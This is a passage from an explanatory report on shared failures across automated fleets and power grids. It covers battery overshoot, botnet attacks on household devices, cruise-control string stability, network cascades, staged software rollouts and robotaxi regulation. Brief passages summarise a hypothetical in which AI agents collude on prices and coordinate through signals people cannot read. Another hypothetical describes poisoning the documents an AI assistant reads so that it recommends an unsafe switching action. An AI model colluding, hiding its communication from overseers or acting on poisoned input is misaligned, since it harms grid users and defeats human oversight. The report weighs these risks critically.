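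In both studies, the devices calculated the best schedule from known prices. Neither study tested controllers that learn from experience, so the worked example of a shifting 700 MW peak has no direct evidence to support it.

### When batteries overshoot

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and some batteries react to signals that change much faster than a nightly price. The Dutch grid operator TenneT explains in *balancing markets* that it publishes prices for imbalances in real time. Companies can then earn money by deliberately departing from their planned supply or demand to help the grid, which is called passive balancing.

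The danger is that too many will help. Suppose that after each announcement all the batteries together change their output by g times the current imbalance. The next imbalance is then

(1 − g) × the last one

If each battery responds by one ten-thousandth of the imbalance, 5,000 batteries have a combined response of g = 0.5 times the imbalance, and a shortage of 100 MW falls to 50 MW and then 25 MW. With 15,000 batteries, g is 1.5, and the same shortage becomes a surplus of 50 MW and then a shortage of 25 MW. With 25,000 batteries, g is 2.5, and the shortage of 100 MW becomes a surplus of 150 MW and then a shortage of 225 MW. Each battery responds the same way in all three cases, so a test of one battery would always show it reducing the imbalance.

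*aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a document from Delft University of Technology, reports that the power system oscillated when home batteries in the Netherlands suddenly began passive balancing at the same time. Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) simulated the Belgian market in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* and warn that reactions may overshoot when many batteries take part. Lips and Lens (2025) reached a similar conclusion from theory in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*.

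Machines can also synchronize without learning or communicating with one another, because they follow the same clock. European power companies long traded electricity mainly in hourly blocks, and power stations changed their output in steps when a new block began, while consumers changed their demand smoothly. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026) describes how this mismatch produces peaks in the frequency of the continental grid at the start of every hour.

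### Attacks through household devices

An attacker could deliberately cause a jump in demand. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects generators, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload a transmission line, and when that line switches off, its current moves to other lines and may overload them too.

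Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated both dangers in *BlackIoT* (2018). On a small standard test grid, a 30% rise in demand made all the generators disconnect. They estimated this would take about 90,000 hacked air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. On a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise set off 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the demand. That would take about 210,000 air conditioners at 1 kW each. Thirty thousand car chargers at 7 kW would add the same total demand, roughly 210 MW.

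Later work makes a national blackout look less likely. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick simulated such attacks on a North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and modeled its protective equipment in detail. Attacks could split the grid or force operators to cut off some customers in a controlled way, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of cases. *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data* (2019) adds that real attackers have only partial knowledge of the grid and the hacked devices, which makes their attacks less severe. The attack it presents relies on public data about charging stations and electricity demand.

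Soltan and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the devices. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) models how the attacker gains that control, by spreading malicious software from device to device until enough are infected to destabilise the grid. In this model, defenders may stop the attack by keeping the infection below the contagion threshold, or at least below the number of devices the attacker needs. All of these results come from simulations.

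### String stability

Cars on a road affect one another through braking, much as batteries affect one another through imbalance prices. When one car slows down, the car behind has to slow down too. A line of cars is string stable if the slowdown shrinks as it passes back along the line, and string unstable if it grows.

Suppose the front car slows by 2 km/h, and each car behind it slows by 10% more than the car ahead. The first follower slows by 2.2 km/h, which its passengers would hardly notice, so researchers testing only two cars would notice almost nothing wrong. But the twenty-fifth follower slows by about 22 km/h, and the fortieth by about 90, which on many roads means stopping.

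Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap from the car in front, can be stable or unstable depending on its settings. In a simple version, the car's acceleration is

k₁(gap − hv) + k₂(u − v)

where v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car in front and h is the gap the system aims for, in seconds of driving. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. If the cars are identical and react without delay, the line is string stable when

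k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, the left side is about 1.7 for a gap of 1.5 seconds, so disturbances grow, and 2.4 for a gap of 2 seconds, so they shrink. Real cars react with a delay, which makes stability harder to achieve.

Some cars on sale have failed this test. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2019), George Gunter and colleagues fitted equations of this general kind, with a delay, to data from more than 1,200 miles of driving in seven 2018 models made under two brands. They found all seven string unstable. Manufacturers may have improved their systems since then. Each owner could easily miss this fault, because cruise control that feels comfortable in one car can produce a jam twenty cars back.

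### Damping waves in Nashville

Human drivers are often string unstable too. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers had 21 or 22 cars drive round a single-lane circle 260 metres long. Nothing blocked the road, but in one run a stop-and-go wave was visible after 93 seconds. The researchers then controlled the speed of one car to smooth the flow, and the wave died down. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave came back when a person took over the car's speed again, which is good evidence that the control had suppressed it.

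On a motorway, other drivers can overtake a smoothing car or cut in front of it. In November 2022 the CIRCLES project tested the idea with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway at the time. The cars' modified cruise control used estimates of the traffic farther ahead, so these cars had a message link as well as a physical one. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) says the project's general goal is to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10%.

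The published results are encouraging but narrower than that goal. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced oscillations in speed and the speed differences between vehicles. Cameras along the road recorded all the traffic, so the researchers could measure the effect on ordinary drivers. Nathan Lichtlé, Kathy Jang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train driving software for the test. In *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), they report that other drivers appeared to use less energy the more closely they followed one of the controlled cars.

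That energy figure comes from applying a fuel-use model to each vehicle's recorded movement, so it depends on the model's accuracy. The Nashville test also had no identical motorway without the 100 cars for comparison, and traffic varies from morning to morning. A trend with distance could also partly reflect where the controlled cars happened to be in the traffic. The ring-road test is clearer evidence that damping works, but the Nashville test better supports the claim that it can work among drivers who have not agreed to take part.

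### Cascades between power and communications

Coupling can also link two different systems. Power stations and substations rely on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. Kolt and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which a power outage causes an internet outage that causes further power outages. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, so at least the first step of this loop occurred.

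In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues gave the standard mathematical account. They took two networks of equal size and paired each node in one with a node in the other, so that neither could work without its partner. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in the power network fail.
2. Any power node cut off from the network's largest connected piece fails too.
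3. The partners of all the failed nodes fail in the communication network.
4. Communication nodes cut off from their own largest piece fail, along with their partners in the power network.
5. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the first step and k the average number of connections per node. In very large random networks, the share P that still works at the end satisfies

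P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network, the bracket is not squared. With k = 4, a single network keeps a large working piece until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and that piece shrinks gradually towards zero. The linked pair collapses after losing only 39%. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and slightly more damage reduces this to almost none. An operator watching the share of working nodes would get little warning.

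Buldyrev and colleagues used the example of the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which failures in the power grid spread to communications and back. But their model is much harsher than a real grid, because many communication sites have batteries or generators, and a cut-off part of a power grid can sometimes keep running on local generators. The model also ignores the physical laws of electricity, which allow a failed line to overload a distant line without harming those nearby.

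These simplifications can reverse the conclusion. Mert Korkali and colleagues, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), compared a model of this type with more detailed models of power and communications. In all but the most extreme of the detailed models, closer coupling made the system less vulnerable because communication let operators respond intelligently during a cascade. The danger of linking two networks therefore depends on what happens when the link fails. A substation benefits from the link if it keeps its last safe setting when it loses contact, but may not if it shuts down.

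### A smart grid run by AI agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical power system in which many of these effects occur. In it, AI agents manage homes, trade electricity and help run the national grid. Trading agents copy one another and create price bubbles, and pricing agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Other agents coordinate the grid using signals they have developed themselves, which people cannot read. A small fault or an attacker then disrupts the signals, coordination breaks down, and the failure grows into a blackout.

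Most of the observed events cited for this risk do not show learning machines affecting one another through roads or power grids. The herding occurred in oil markets, and the 2010 "flash crash" occurred in financial markets. Neither the 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian households nor the Italian blackout required AI agents to coordinate with each other.

Simulations support some individual steps in the chain from copied trades to a blackout. In one cited simulation, competing charging companies used pricing software that learned by trial and error, and the software showed moderate signs of collusion. In another, learned communication cut the number of messages in a smart grid by 30% to 40% while voltage stability stayed the same or improved, which is evidence of a benefit. The full chain rests on reasoning, and the paper presents it as exploratory.

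The step from a bubble in electricity prices to an overloaded grid looks especially doubtful. Traders who follow a trend buy more when the price rises, which pushes it up further, but chargers wait when the price rises. A bubble would therefore tend to reduce flexible demand, and the scenario doesn't show how it would overload the grid. Overshooting batteries are a more plausible route, since they have already caused oscillations with much simpler software.

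Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. Of these, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend, but only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. The researchers call the evidence on these spreading failures sparse and note that their counts reflect how much public research exists, not how often failures happen.

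Their power-grid example is also hypothetical. In it, an attacker tampers with documents that an AI assistant uses, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, and neighbouring systems come under strain. The example does show how two electricity companies with no cable between them could make the same switching mistake on the same day because they bought the same assistant.

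## Design and rules that limit shared failures

If one of those two electricity companies had started using the assistant a month before the other, its mistake could have served as a warning. A staged rollout uses the same idea within a fleet. The operator sends an update to a few machines first, and to more machines only if no fault appears.

### Trying an update on a few cars

Suppose a new release stops a car once per 1,000 vehicle-hours, and engineers need 10 hours after the first stop to recognise the fault. The table shows what happens if the operator sends the release to 30, 300 or all 3,000 of its taxis.

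| Cars with the new release | Average wait for the first stop | Further stops in the next 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 hours | 0.3 |
| 300 | 3.3 hours | 3 |
| 3,000 | 20 minutes | 30 |

A small trial prevents nearly all the harm, but it has to run for a long time. Thirty cars have only about a 51% chance of revealing the fault within a day. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 vehicle-hours, which is 100 hours for 30 cars or 10 hours for 300. A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find.

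The example also assumes that a single stop alerts the engineers. If cars already stop once per 1,000 hours for other reasons, a 100-hour trial of 30 cars will produce about six stops with the fault and three without it. Even without the fault, about one trial in twelve would have six or more stops, so the engineers could easily dismiss the result.

Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, recommend automated monitors that compare updated cars with the rest of the fleet. They also describe checks that come before the trial. Engineers replay old sensor recordings through the new software, run it in simulation, and then run it in real cars in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but doesn't control the car. The whole fleet could run a release this way and collect 3,000 vehicle-hours in an hour. However, shadow mode can't show how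 other drivers or remote helpers would have reacted to the new software's decisions. The article describes good practice but doesn't measure how many faults each check catches.

### What a trial misses

A four-day trial of 30 cars probably won't reveal a fault that only a city-wide blackout triggers. If a city has one such blackout every three years, the trial has about a 0.4% chance of including one. Even if it did, 30 cars would not overload 70 remote helpers. The delays in San Francisco arose because hundreds of cars were in the blackout area, so a small trial during that blackout might have gone well.

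A gradual release did not catch Waymo's school-bus fault. The software took about four weeks to reach the fleet broadly, and the first known violation came only after that. One likely reason is that the few cars running the software early in the release encountered few stopped school buses.

Urgent security fixes are a reason to move faster, since an infection that doubles every day would grow sixteenfold during a four-day trial. But CrowdStrike's faulty file was a security update too. The company sent it to everyone at once and later promised to stage such files. An operator in a hurry can use a larger trial group for a shorter time and accept a few more stops.

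Bhattacharjee and Shi also advise against saving up changes for a few large releases. Saving them up leaves known faults in the cars for longer and makes it harder for engineers to tell which change caused a new fault.

### Running different models

An operator could also split the fleet evenly between two separately developed models, so that a fault in one leaves half the machines working. This helps only if the models fail in different situations.

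John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

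Using different versions still helped. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three versions would have failed about 37 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

Elliot Kim and colleagues also found that the language models they compared shared errors more often than chance would explain. The two studies measure different things, and neither concerns driving. They give good reason to doubt that two driving models would fail independently, but they don't show how often both would fail on the same flooded street.

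A second model may also be worse than the first. Suppose the first model stops a car once per 1,000 hours of driving and the second does so twice as often. If each runs half of a 3,000-car fleet, a fault in one model can stop at most 1,500 cars instead of 3,000, but average stops rise from 3 to 4.5 an hour. The operator also has to develop and test two models, each with half as many miles on the road.

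Keeping the second model as a backup avoids the everyday drawback. Airbus airliners, for example, have long carried two kinds of flight-control computer with different software. But a taxi's backup model would have little driving experience, so the operator might not discover its faults until an emergency.

### When the connection is lost

A shared service can also stop cars that run different models, if they all rely on it. If the commentary on Wuhan is right, Baidu's cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with a cloud service. A better local fallback would let each car leave the traffic lane and park without outside help. The car must carry enough maps and computing power to do this, and its fallback software should be separate from the software that may have failed. But if a hundred cars try to park at the same kerb, some will still block the road.

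A charger's local fallback can be very simple. Great Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require smart chargers to be able to charge a car even after losing their network connection. Chargers must also wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before starting or changing their charging. In the earlier example of 100,000 cars that each charge for an hour, this delay would spread the 700 MW jump over ten minutes. The peak would still reach 700 MW, because all the cars would then charge together for fifty minutes.

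Wider random spacing lowers the peak, as it did in the simulation by Hein and colleagues, but randomly timed charging may miss the cheapest hours.

### Separating a fleet into groups

An operator can give each part of a fleet its own servers, security keys and update schedule. If 3,000 cars are split into ten equal groups with one server each, a server failure stops 300 cars instead of all 3,000. But ten servers fail about ten times as often as one, so the average number of stopped cars stays about the same. Separation therefore helps when one large failure does more harm than ten small ones, for example when it could leave enough stopped cars in a district to block ambulances.

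Separate keys would have made it harder to extend the attack on Philips lamps, because one stolen key worked on every lamp of the same kind. Barriers between groups can also reduce transmission below the level an infection needs to keep spreading, though the evidence comes from mathematical models. The operator has to pay for extra equipment, and lessons may take longer to pass between groups. Separation also doesn't protect against a flaw in a model that every group runs.

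### Rollback and limits on learning

Rollback means returning to the previous software. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe a common method, in which a car keeps two copies of its software and writes each update over the inactive one. If the new version fails, the car switches back to the old one without downloading anything. The update should include the matching maps and settings, because old software may misread a new map.

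Rolling back to an earlier copy would help with a crash like CrowdStrike's, provided that the part of the computer that switches copies still works. But rollback can restore old security holes. If poisoned data caused the fault, the operator also has to remove that data from the training store, or the next version will learn from it again.

Limiting learning in the field reduces the number of faults that need rolling back. The simplest limit is to fix the weights while a car drives and test every new set before release, but the car can then repeat a mistake until it receives new weights. Where machines do send weight changes, the centre can cap their size or use robust aggregation, which worked against some simulated attacks and failed against others.

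### People to answer many calls at once

Waymo would need many more than its 70 remote helpers if it planned for simultaneous calls. If each of the 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout area asked one question at the same moment, and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo would need about 210 helpers to answer them all within two minutes. Most of those helpers would have little to do on an ordinary day. If all 3,000 cars asked at once, the company would need 750.

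Training other employees to help in an emergency would cost less than hiring hundreds of full-time helpers. Changing the software so that cars send fewer requests for help may cost less still, and Waymo did this after the blackout. Extra helpers can't reach a car that has lost its connection, and they can make mistakes, like the helper in Michigan who misidentified a school bus. The blackout showed that there were too few helpers, but no operator seems to have published a test of an emergency reserve.

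### Testing the whole fleet

A rehearsal could have revealed that shortage earlier. The operator could simulate a blackout with hundreds of cars among dark traffic lights, and send the cars' questions to real helpers at the usual staffing level to see whether a queue builds up. It could also cut the connection to real cars on a closed site to see where they stop. Netflix has long run a similar test, switching off its own servers at random to check that its service keeps working.

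In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, the engineer Philip Koopman argued that, after the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A rehearsal could provide part of that proof, but only for the kinds of disaster that people anticipate and rehearse.

Operators could also report the largest simultaneous failure alongside the failure rate per vehicle. They could measure this as the largest share of a district's cars that needed outside help within the same ten minutes. A rate per mile doesn't even show the total number of accidents. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

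The largest failure so far can be much smaller than the largest possible one. If a fleet halts completely once every eleven years on average, a one-year record has only about a 9% chance of including a halt. Rehearsal results would therefore be a useful addition to the record.

Power companies already plan for simultaneous failures. The continental European grid keeps 3,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of its two largest generating units. If one bad update switched on about 430,000 car chargers of 7 kW at once, they would use up the whole reserve.

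### Recalls in the United States

US regulators mostly deal with driving software after it is on the road. Makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves the software first. Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations, a maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it and estimate how many vehicles have it. Despite the name, a software recall often doesn't require owners to return their cars, because the maker sends the repair over the air.

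Recalls work well for faults that every car has, since one report can cover the whole fleet. They work less well for the failure during the San Francisco blackout, which came from the number of cars and the size of the helper staff. A recall also doesn't guarantee that the repair works. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo resumed freeway trips in July 2026 after its construction-zone repair but stopped them again in November.

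### California's robotaxi rules

A company needs a permit to run a robotaxi service in California. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to provide a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. The company must also explain what its cars do when the communication link fails, and how they move out of traffic, as far as practicable, when the driving system fails.

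Many of these requirements still apply to individual vehicles. The company certifies that "the vehicle" complies after at least 50,000 miles of testing on public roads in each phase. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. A test of that length has about an 8% chance of including an event that happens once per million kilometres, and it doesn't have to involve many cars in one place.

One rule could even make a fleet more uniform. It bars cars owned or leased by anyone other than the maker from driving themselves until they have every available update that the maker has fully validated and released. This removes known faults quickly, but it leaves little room for keeping some of those cars on an older version as a precaution.

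Other rules do apply to whole fleets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced several of them on 28 April, some with later starting dates. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that this direction must go to the company's fleet. Sending it requires a working connection, which a blackout may cut. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and the department can limit a fleet's size where public safety requires it.

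Another law, SB 1246, more directly addresses failures like the one in San Francisco. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2028 and requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote-help sessions that may take place at once. If a fleet-wide failure may endanger traffic or delay emergency crews, companies must immediately tell local authorities where their cars are and send technicians to those that nobody can recover remotely. They must also report data on such failures every quarter. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that penalties apply when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

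Legislators considered requiring one helper for every three cars, then one for every five, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A later version, described by the California State Assembly, required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls. In the summary of the final law, the staffing duty covers local technicians and the duty about simultaneous sessions covers communications capacity, so a company could have the capacity for a thousand conversations at once without employing enough people to handle them.

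### Europe and the United Nations

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates in the European Union and other places that apply it. A maker needs a certified system for managing updates. The maker must check in advance which vehicles an update is compatible with and whether it affects safety, and must protect the update against tampering. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state. Approval covers every vehicle of a type, but the regulation doesn't require the maker to try an update on a few cars first. The rule on failed updates wouldn't cover a harmful update that installs correctly on every car.

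Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI with a safety role in running road traffic or the electricity supply. If such a system continues to learn after sale, its maker must design it to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The same paragraph calls for high-risk systems to be resilient to faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems, and names backup plans as one way to achieve this.

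These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain other EU safety laws. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law.

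Under the Act, AI systems are mostly assessed one at a time, so two companies' chargers could each comply and still together overload the same cable. Kolt and colleagues also criticise the Act's separate definition of "systemic risk", because it covers effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable" and so largely excludes unpredictable cascades.

### China's response to Wuhan

China's mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it covers how makers manage updates and what a vehicle must do if one fails. A government notice of February 2025 also requires makers to file updates with the authorities before sending them out, and forbids using updates to hide defects. Filing gives officials a chance to intervene, but it does not test the update on a small group of cars first.

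After the Wuhan stoppage, officials suspended new autonomous driving licences, so no company could add robotaxis or enter a new city, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that cites unnamed sources. Officials also told local governments to review their own safety arrangements. Other companies' existing services kept running.

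The review ended in late June 2026 and licensing gradually resumed, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Residents' videos have shown Baidu's cars back on Wuhan's roads since early July, some with safety drivers. Neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, so outsiders couldn't check whether other fleets had the same weakness.

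In August China also published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must show that their systems can match the safety of human drivers. A hundred cars that each meet this standard on an ordinary day could still all stop at the same time.

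Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that rules for self-driving vehicles tend to focus on testing and certification before use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, includes what is in effect a driving test for cars.

### Would fleet-wide duties do more good than harm?

The best argument for fleet-wide duties is that people other than the operator suffer much of the harm. A company loses some fares when its cars block a street, but it doesn't bear most of the harm from a late ambulance. It may therefore spend too little on spare helpers and rehearsals. Koopman and Missy Cummings want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, which would suit failures that grow with the number of cars.

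Kolt and colleagues give another reason to act early, which is that by the time officials fully understand a cascading failure, it may be too late to contain it. Lockdowns, similarly, work best before an infection has spread. But early rules rest on little evidence, so they also want the rules to change as evidence comes in.

Opponents object most strongly to fixed requirements. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised the early staffing ratio of one helper for every three to five cars because it ignored how often cars need help. The objection is fair for ordinary days, when that many helpers would be very wasteful, but the ratio suits a disaster in which the whole fleet needs help at once.

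Delaying updates can also injure people. Suppose a release repairs a fault that injures someone once per million vehicle-hours. Holding it back from 2,970 cars for 110 hours allows about 0.33 injuries that a faster release would have prevented. If one release in 500 introduces a dangerous fault, and the trial would always catch it, the delay is worthwhile only if such a fault would injure more than about 160 people. Delaying a release that only adds a feature causes no injuries, so it would be a mistake to use the same waiting period for every update.

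Taking cars off the road can also cause deaths, if they are safer than the drivers who replace them. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet that drives four million miles a week had half that rate, and its passengers switched to ordinary cars, a one-week suspension would cause about 0.024 extra deaths, or one death for every 42 such suspensions. For a fleet 300 times as large, a one-week suspension would cause about seven extra deaths. Long suspensions like the one in Wuhan would then be very hard to justify on safety grounds alone, unless the fleet was likely to do comparable harm.

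These drawbacks are smaller for some duties than for others. A blackout rehearsal takes staff time, and reporting the largest simultaneous failure takes some record-keeping, but neither has to delay a fix or take a car off the road.
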